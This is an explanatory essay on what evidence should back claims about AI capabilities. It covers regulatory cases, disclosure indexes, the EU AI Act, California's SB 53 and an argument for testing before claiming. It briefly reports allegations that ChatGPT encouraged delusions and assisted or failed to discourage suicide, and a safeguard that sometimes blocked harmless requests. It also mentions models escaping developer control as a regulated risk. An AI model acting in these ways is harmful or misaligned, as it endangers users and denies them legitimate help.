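In METR's first trial, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so such impressions can be far from the truth. The survey also compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, and the percentages may have risen because those who found it useless stopped early. For example, if 100 people start using Copilot, 60 find it helpful from the first day, and 20 of the others give up by week ten, the share of satisfied users rises from 60% to 75% even though nobody has become more productive.

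The division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. During the review, Microsoft also permanently withdrew five other claims, including that users wrote a first draft 43% faster and that a company could expect a return of 112% to 457% over three years. The division therefore never judged the evidence for them. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions about its wording but agreed to follow the recommendations.

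### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses, so its product is the closest of the four to the discharge-letter example. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a statement the model has made up.

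In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal commitment to the state. Healthcare Dive reports that the company denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement.

To support the claim, a company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. By the 3/*n* rule (3 / 0.00001 = 300,000), it could then be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If it found one severe error, it would need to check about 474,000 summaries for the same confidence.

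Checking a summary means comparing it with the patient's record, which is slow. Clinical Trials Arena describes a study in which a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to mark the errors in one AI-generated summary. At that speed, the work would be:

| Severe error rate to rule out | Summaries to check, if none has a severe error | Hours of clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 3,000 | 4,600 |
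| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 3 million | 4.6 million |

The clinicians in that study marked errors in detail, and people looking only for severe ones could work faster. But even at five minutes per summary, checking 300,000 summaries would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. The researchers also tried software that finds hallucinations automatically. A company could use such software to save time, but it would first have to measure how many severe errors the software misses.

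The last row of the table is relevant because Pieces' chief executive said in 2023 that the company was on track for less than one severe error in a million summaries. The same announcement (Pieces Technologies, 2023) gives the rate at the time as "less than 0.1%" in one place and "<.001" in another. These agree if the second is a proportion, but adding a percent sign to it would make the rate look a hundred times lower. Texas challenged that lower rate, which may have come from such a mistake or had some other origin.

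Pieces had also generated more than a million summaries by then, but that number is evidence of safety only if somebody has checked the summaries. A hospital executive quoted in the announcement pointed out that clinicians had edited few of them. A low edit rate is some evidence of quality, but clinicians also leave a summary unedited when they miss an error in it.

By the time of the Texas case, the company had generated 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 summaries would contain a severe error; at 1 in 1,000, about 5,400 would. A hospital that relied on the lower rate might reasonably decide that its nurses did not need to check each summary.

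A developer with a smaller budget can still make a useful claim. If physicians check 3,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, the developer can report exactly that, along with its definition of "severe".

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

One of the best-known corrections, which did not involve regulators, concerned a claim about GPT-5 and mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems.

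Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website of these problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. His website listed a problem as open if he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post.

Finding those papers was useful, since a solution can go unnoticed for decades in an obscure journal that uses different terminology. Weil could truthfully have said that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that a specialist website listed as open. Instead he presented these search results as mathematical discoveries. He could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom what "open" meant.

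A year later AI was making such discoveries. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of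 Lean, and they certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

Alpöge's evidence was far better than Weil's. Anyone with enough computing power can run the proof through the checker without trusting Claude or Anthropic. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they can do this by reading a small part of the file.

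A proof checker would not have caught Weil's error, because it tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. An earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have made its author famous, so nobody had to search the literature for one. But a company that claims to have discovered a solution to a little-known problem needs both a correct proof and a thorough search for earlier ones.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis establishes that Claude, working with an expert, made one of the most important discoveries in mathematics. Levent Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof cannot establish how often Claude would succeed on other open problems, or with a less expert partner. To claim a success rate, a developer would have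 to report how many problems it tried the model on, including those where the model made no progress.

### True claims and justified claims

AI's successes in 2026 do not show that Weil was right in 2025. His claim was about ten particular problems, and it was false. Even if one of the ten had turned out to be unsolved after all, he would have had no good grounds for saying so when he did. Whether a claim is true and whether the speaker was justified in making it are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

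| | Good evidence at the time | No good evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Alpöge releases a proof that a computer has checked | The discharge-letter developer advertises after trying one letter, and a later trial goes well |
| **False** | The developer finds no dangerous errors in 200 letters and says the rate is below 1.5%, but had a lucky sample | Weil announces ten solutions on the basis of a website's label |

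Under the reasonable-basis rule, both claims in the right-hand column would be violations if they appeared in advertisements. The FTC might not pursue the true one, since it said in its 1984 statement that a complaint is often inappropriate when later evidence proves a claim. But the developer could not have known that the trial would go well, and hospitals that bought the product in the meantime unknowingly took a risk.

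The developer with the lucky sample did nothing wrong at first. But if it later learns of dangerous errors and keeps advertising the same rate, it does so without good evidence.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the best and most reliable answer they can, so a company deceives its users if it secretly steers its model away from a correct answer to serve some other objective.

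The proposal does not treat ordinary errors as deceptive. If the discharge-letter product leaves out a drug because the model failed to find it, that alone would not be a violation. But if the developer designed the product to leave out frightening prognoses because patients rated cheerful summaries higher, the developer would have to disclose this to users prominently, not just in the terms of service.

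According to DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), a company may also deceive people by misrepresenting how likely its product is to be wrong. This part of the proposal applies most directly to capability claims, but it adds little to the existing rule because the FTC could already have challenged a false error rate.

Much of the proposal concerns state law. It followed a December 2025 executive order that required the FTC to address how state AI laws interact with federal rules on deception. The proposal names Colorado's AI law, which the FTC thinks could lead companies to alter correct outputs to avoid unequal results for protected groups. Complying with state law would not by itself protect such a company from a federal deception claim. The FTC's two commissioners, both Republicans, voted for the proposal.

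In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the FTC did not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer and that it ignored Supreme Court decisions protecting free speech in new media. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

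The objection about deceived consumers is strong. The FTC quotes companies' marketing, but an advertisement that calls a chatbot "helpful" does not obviously promise that only accuracy influences its answers. In its 1984 statement, the FTC recommended consumer surveys to find out how much evidence people expect behind a claim. A survey could also show what people think AI companies are promising.

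The public comment period ended on 31 July, and DiResta still described the statement as a proposal on 19 August. Even the final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law and would create no new legal duties.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

In a much broader challenge, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports their allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The courts have not decided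 whether the allegations are true.

Claiming a chatbot is safe for children is in some ways like claiming a model cannot do something. A developer would have to show that harmful conversations are very rare across everything children might type, including over weeks of use. A test of 1,000 short conversations might miss a problem that develops only in long ones. The word "safe" also has no agreed threshold. With hundreds of millions of users, even one seriously harmful conversation in a million would affect many people.

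If the suits go to trial, a court may have to decide what "safe" means in an advertisement for a general-purpose product and what evidence a company needs before using the word.

### The limits of the decided cases

None of the four companies went to trial over its evidence. DoNotPay and Workado settled with the FTC, which can issue a complaint with only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Pieces disputed the allegations throughout, and Microsoft took part in a voluntary industry review. The cases are therefore good evidence of what regulators object to, but weaker evidence of what the companies did and of what a court would require.

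Regulators also choose which companies to pursue, and may prefer cases they can win easily. In one case DiResta describes, several companies sold "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations near their smart devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to anybody, and the companies were reselling email lists. Such a case offers little guidance to a developer that has a good benchmark score and wants to know how broad a claim it can make. The cases also cannot show how common unsupported claims are, because nobody has drawn a random sample of AI advertisements and asked for the evidence.

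Enforcement can change with the government, too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden innovation. That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. But that case was mainly about what users might do with the tool, and the FTC has continued to act against unsupported claims. It finalised the DoNotPay and Workado orders by unanimous votes under different chairs.

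The most important gap is that the decided cases are mostly about narrow products or specific features. Workado's detector had one task, which the students had already measured. Copilot is a broader product, but the National Advertising Division reviewed claims about particular functions, such as working with long files. None of the four cases settles how much evidence a developer needs before saying that a general-purpose model can write software or explain a diagnosis. From these cases, a lawyer could confidently tell the discharge-letter developer that one letter is too few and that the test letters should resemble those of the hospitals it advertises to, but not whether to test 200 letters or 3,000.

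## What developers publish and what the law makes them record

A hospital considering the discharge-letter product can seek the developer's evidence without waiting for a regulator to demand it. Large AI developers publish a good deal about their models, and some laws now require them to record or publish more. But little of this material concerns the particular tasks customers buy a product for.

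### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a "model card", with every trained model. The card would state the model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, test data, performance measures and results. Developers would report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups. One example gave error rates by age and gender for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

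A smile detector has one task, so its developer can state the intended use in a sentence and then test it. The format is harder to fill in for a general-purpose model. Its developer could list "summarising documents" as an intended use, but would still have to decide which documents to test the model on, and make similar decisions for hundreds of other uses.

Developers of these models now often publish a longer document, called a system card, which also covers the safeguards and software around the model. Free Systems' online collection *Model Cards* indexes 28 cards from nine developers, 24 of them from 2026. It lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

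Much of a typical system card is about danger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the section order of Anthropic's November 2026 card, which summarizes the training and then covers tests for biological and other severe risks, cybersecurity, safeguards, and the model's safety when it uses tools. Cards tend to report ordinary capabilities late. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, gives its results on the BenchCAD benchmark in Section 8.15.4.

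Anthropic (2026) later corrected that section, which had described a change to the grading that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. Anyone who followed the description would have graded the answers differently from Anthropic. The mistake was small, and readers could learn of it because Anthropic lists its corrections at the front of the card. The developer of the discharge-letter product should list a correction in the same way if it finds that its pharmacists used an older scoring sheet than the one it published.

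### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers have published an index of how much the makers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) disclose about their work. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

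Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the three figures are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, explains that they deliberately made several indicators harder to meet. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities. Now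 it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

Four indicators deal directly with capabilities:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The capabilities it optimised for in later training | 7 |
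| Results of capability evaluations, published when it releases the model | 12 |
| The code and prompts that others need to repeat the evaluations | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test data | 0 |

Nearly every company publishes test scores, but outsiders can seldom check them. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts. Another tester who lacks the prompts may get a different score from the same model, as Jo and Wilson found when they reworded questions. Outsiders also can't tell how much of a score comes from memorised answers unless the company reports how much the test overlaps with the training data.

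Even the 12 companies that met the second indicator may not have tested every use they advertise, since a company can earn the point without doing so. The scores describe the companies' leading models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, and companies may have changed their practices since.

Companies disclosed much less about risks. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated risks before releasing a model and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could increase the company's legal liability. A company that wants to sell its model also has a reason to publish a flattering score without the details that would let a competitor challenge it.

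### Documentation for products

The Transparency Index covers models, but a hospital buys a product built on a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agent products, including ChatGPT Agent, web browsers that can fill in forms and place orders, and software that businesses use to build their own agents.

The researchers recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents as of the end of 2025. They used only public sources and corrections from the companies, and did not test the agents. Only nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks. The researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card.

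The figure of nine out of 30 partly reflects a strict rule, since Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself and not about the model inside it. Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish many benchmark scores. The rule is right for judging claims about a product, because added tools and instructions can change the model's performance. The companies may also have run tests they did not publish, and only four of them sent the researchers substantive comments.

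Some companies would find it hard to test everything their customers do with their products. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build agents by filling in templates, and runs them on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues note that neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributes. If a clinic used HubSpot's templates to build an agent for discharge letters, HubSpot could have evidence that the template works in general, but only the clinic could test the finished agent on its own letters.

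### How marketing pages present capabilities

Most customers see capability claims on a company's website rather than in a system card. In *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models on their websites. They followed links from each model's homepage to news releases, blog posts, technical reports and pages about particular uses, and collected as much as they could find, concentrating on models released in 2024 and 2025. Each researcher read different parts of the collection, and they interpreted it together in weekly meetings.

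Zhang and colleagues found that developers convey what a model can do in two main ways. One is the example prompt, usually in a long list and often with the model's answer. A ChatGPT page, for example, included prompts asking the model to help find a non-slip yoga mat and to explain nostalgia to a kindergartener. OpenAI's page for GPT-5 listed "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk" together as uses. Zhang and colleagues observe that such lists make every item look equally achievable, although the standards for a good poem and for good advice about cancer have little in common.

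A developer can also use a single example to illustrate a very broad claim. To illustrate the promise that people could "learn anything" with its Gemini 3 model, Google showed a video in which someone uploads one scientific paper and asks for interactive visuals to explain it. The video shows that the model produced visuals, but not whether the person learned anything from them.

The other way is the benchmark table, in which each row is a test and each column a model. Footnotes or links usually explain how the company ran the tests. These tables put very different tests side by side as if they measured similar things, and Meta and Google even included the models' prices. Zhang and colleagues also raise a problem of construct validity when they object to describing GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, as "PhD-level", since completing a PhD has little to do with answering exam questions.

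The companies usually present benchmark results somewhat apart from the uses they advertise, but a reader can sometimes connect the two. OpenAI named health as one of GPT-5's main capabilities and reported a leading score on HealthBench Hard, a test of responses to difficult health questions. The score is useful evidence for the health claim, but it may not predict how well GPT-5 helps patients. A patient asking about their own cancer risk may omit details that a test question supplies, as participants did in the Oxford study of medical advice.

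Zhang and colleagues argue that the marketing presents very different human activities as interchangeable skills that people can rent from a company, and that this supports a form of capitalism in which workers must constantly adapt. They think correcting exaggerated claims is useful but leaves this way of thinking intact.

Readers can accept the observations about lists and tables without accepting that conclusion. The study is interpretive. It does not count how many advertised uses are supported by a benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately set aside whether particular claims are true. They may be right that factual corrections will not settle how society should use AI, but a hospital deciding whether to send patients a summary still needs to know whether the summary will be accurate.

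### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act sets different rules for general-purpose models than for systems with a specific high-risk purpose. Article 53 places duties on providers of general-purpose models, mainly the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market. Two of these duties concern the models' capabilities.

Article 53(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is intended to perform, its architecture, its training data and its energy consumption. Only the annex's second section, which covers models with "systemic risk", requires a detailed description of evaluation methods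 and results. Providers of other models must still keep their evaluation results, but the annex gives them little guidance on what to evaluate.

Article 53(1)(b) also requires the provider to give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to have a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII again requires the provider to list the intended tasks and practical details such as the maximum length of input, but does not specifically require test scores. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

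In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form with sections on the model's properties, distribution, use, training, data, computing power and energy. Under "use", the provider describes either intended or restricted uses. A developer could write "summarising documents" there without reporting how well the model does this. The form marks which answers go to companies that build on the model and which go only to authorities on request. The Code encourages providers to consider publishing the information, but does not commit them to it. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher on transparency, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

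### Declaring accuracy for a high-risk system

The Act requires much more specific evidence for a high-risk AI system. The evidence required depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, technical documentation, promotional materials and sales statements. A developer that advertises its product for a task therefore helps to define the purpose against which the product is assessed under the Act, much as a maker gives an artefact a function by communicating a use plan.

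Several articles then require evidence about that purpose:

- Article 9(8) requires testing before the system goes on the market, against measures and thresholds that the provider has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose.
- Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and how it measured them, in the instructions for use.
- Article 13(3) requires the instructions to cover foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.
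- Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation, includes test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

These provisions would stop a provider from choosing the pass mark after testing, and would give a hospital a figure to compare with its own results, though none of them sets a minimum percentage.

The discharge-letter product may not fall under these rules. The Act counts a system as high-risk if Annex III lists its use, and that list includes emergency triage of patients. It also counts AI that is a medical device or other regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment under other EU law. Software that only rewrites a letter in plain language might fall outside both categories, while software that advised patients on changing a dose would be more likely to count as a medical device. The developer could therefore have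 to declare an accuracy figure to a hospital for one version of its product but not for another, even though both run on the same model.

Article 25 transfers a provider's duties to any organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that turned an ordinary chatbot into a triage tool would have to produce the evidence required of a provider.

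The two sets of rules take effect on different dates. The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Act originally applied the rules for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a provider should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original dates.

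### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires these developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. They can include the report in a system card.

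Every report must state the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of harmful behavior by the model, such as helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

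The same section prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Large developers can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 covers a large developer's claim that its model cannot help anybody build a biological weapon when the developer's own tests suggest otherwise. A claim made without evidence that the model can summarise discharge letters falls under advertising law instead. For ordinary tasks like this, SB 53 requires only a statement of intended uses, and a developer can list a use without saying how well the model performs it.

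The table compares the duties under both laws.

| Rule | Useful capabilities | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53: general-purpose models | Record the intended tasks and evaluation results; explain capabilities and limitations to companies that build on the model | No separate risk tests |
| AI Act, Article 55: models with systemic risk | No further duty | Evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
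| AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15: high-risk systems | Test for the intended purpose and declare accuracy | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| SB 53: frontier models | State the intended uses | Make no false statements about catastrophic risk; large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments |

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

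Lawmakers have good reason to focus on danger, since companies already have a commercial incentive to publish good capability scores. But neither the market nor these laws ensure that a general-purpose model's public score comes from a test of the advertised task. Only the rules for high-risk systems tie the test directly to the system's intended purpose.

### Tracing a claim to its evaluation

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its executive summary says they have "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". As evidence, it reports that both do at least as well as the earlier Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity evaluations in the card, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

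A reader can therefore trace this claim to named evaluations, which suit it well because it only ranks Anthropic's own models. They would be weaker evidence that the model can find the flaws in a particular hospital's software, which may be older or more unusual than the software in the tests.

A customer also has to check which version a result describes. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer Fable users' queries on some topics. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests.

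These safeguards can lower scores on ordinary tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (Paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic put both 5.1 versions in one benchmark table, with a footnote on the difference between them. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Because Anthropic published both figures, Fable's customers could see the score for the version they would get.

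In the description of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". The introduction lists things the models did before release, such as designing three working electronic devices and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. Setting a new bar also means doing better than other models, so a customer needs scores for Fable 5.2 and its competitors on the same tests to check that claim.

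## Whether a documented evaluation should come before the claim

US advertising law requires a developer to have a reasonable basis for its claims, but the decided cases do not settle how much testing this requires for a general-purpose model. A stricter duty would require the developer to evaluate its product on the advertised task and record the method and results before publishing the claim.

### Why the duty would fall on developers

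Hospitals and patients mostly take a developer's word for what its product does. This is reasonable only if developers usually know whether their claims are true, which is the competence assumption. A developer that advertises without evidence benefits from trust that more careful companies have earned, and makes that trust less reasonable.

The developer can also find out things that its customers cannot. It can test the model with and without filters, search its records for failed requests, and check whether the test letters were in the training data. A hospital that has only a chat window can do none of this, and some customers lack the expertise to judge a system at all. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a British case in which the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for students who had sent someone else to take their English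 exam. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office, which controls immigration, had nobody who could check the results, but it began cancelling visas. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the tests that ETS called invalid, it wrongly accused between about 340 and 10,200 people.

The students had not bought the software or chosen to rely on it. Raji and colleagues collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of an AI or data-driven system reportedly caused harm, and in many of them the people harmed were not customers. In Michigan, a state system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Unlike a dissatisfied customer, Russell had no contract to cancel. A patient who receives a faulty discharge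 summary is in a similar position, because the hospital chose the product.

The law may not help these people much. In the United States, people can sue over a defective product they did not buy, but Raji and colleagues found that, as of 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. They conclude that adequate assessment should be "a minimum requirement for mass deployment".

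They selected cases in which something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often AI products fail. Most of the systems were also much narrower and less capable than today's general-purpose models. But the same people suffer when a claim about a better model is false, and customers may check a very capable model less carefully.

### Inductive risk

How much evidence a developer needs may depend on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers discuss this as inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists have to decide when it is strong enough. They should want far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

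A simple calculation from decision theory makes the idea more precise. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *B* the benefit of making it if it is true, and *H* the harm of making it if it is false. Making the claim does more good than harm on average if:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, so *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the claim needs to be only slightly more likely true than false. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the probability that the claim is true must be above 99%. The calculation also includes the loss from too much caution, since patients who never get a good summary lose the benefit *B*. However, much of the benefit of a capability claim goes to the developer as revenue, while patients bear most of the harm. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore accept too little evidence.

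Some philosophers reject Rudner's argument. Richard Jeffrey held that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to decide what to do. Rudner had already answered this idea by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Isaac Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that science can set its standards of evidence without social values, and that using social values to set them encourages wishful thinking.

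These objections are much weaker against a duty for developers. Advertising a product to hospitals is an action with consequences the developer can foresee, so even someone who agrees with Levi can accept that the stakes matter. The warning about wishful thinking still applies to the test itself. The stakes should influence how many summaries the pharmacists check and what pass mark the developer sets, but not whether a pharmacist marks a particular summary as correct.

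Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, applies the idea to two image classifiers that researchers built in roughly the same way. One distinguishes melanoma from healthy moles, and the other is supposed to identify people's sexual orientation from their faces. Doctors already use a mole's appearance in diagnosis, so the first classifier has independent support. The link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, similar theories have been used to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world. Sullivan concludes that the second classifier needs considerably more outside evidence before anyone accepts its apparent findings, and that higher risk also calls for more insight into how a model reaches its answers. Sullivan is writing about scientific explanation, but the point also applies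 to products. If a developer cannot explain how its product works, the product needs more testing as the stakes rise.

### Objections to a duty to test

Grill (2024) points out in *Constructing Capabilities* that nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything people might do with it. Similarly, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that listing every hazard before a system goes into operation, as engineers traditionally do, is infeasible for AI.

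A duty to test before claiming is much narrower, since it covers only the tasks the developer chooses to advertise. A developer whose website lists fifty uses can test all fifty or shorten the list. For a claim such as "works with any document", it could test the product on a random sample of the documents users submit, with their permission, and report the results.

The cost of testing is a more serious problem, especially for small companies and for developers who give their models away. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how regulators should weigh such costs under EU law. A measure must serve its aim, be the least burdensome of the equally effective options, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. They suggest considering the developer's size and starting with cheap tests. In their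 cybersecurity example, a regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the code that contains a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. If the model succeeds, the regulator can require more realistic and expensive tests, such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

Mougan and colleagues write about dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models, but a small developer could test a useful capability in the same order. It might start with 20 short, clean discharge letters and stop if the product fails on six or more. A product with a true success rate of 90% would fail that often only about 1% of the time. If the product does well, the developer can go on to 200 realistic letters. A pharmacist could check those summaries in about 67 hours, at 20 minutes each.

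A developer that cannot afford a documented evaluation can still release its model and say that the model has not been tested on discharge letters. A company's small size gives patients no reason to accept weaker evidence. Developers of open-weight models cannot control how other people modify those models, so they should limit their claims to the version and prompt they tested. They could also publish their test materials so that others can share the work of testing.

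Another objection is that models change faster than anyone can document them. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) takes financial auditing as a template, because auditors ask for more evidence where an error would matter more and repeat their checks over time. The discharge-letter developer could date its results, test the product on a stored set of letters after every update, and withdraw the claim if performance fell. It would have to add new letters regularly to avoid tuning the product to the old ones. If the product changes too quickly even for this, customers cannot rely on a claim about an earlier version.

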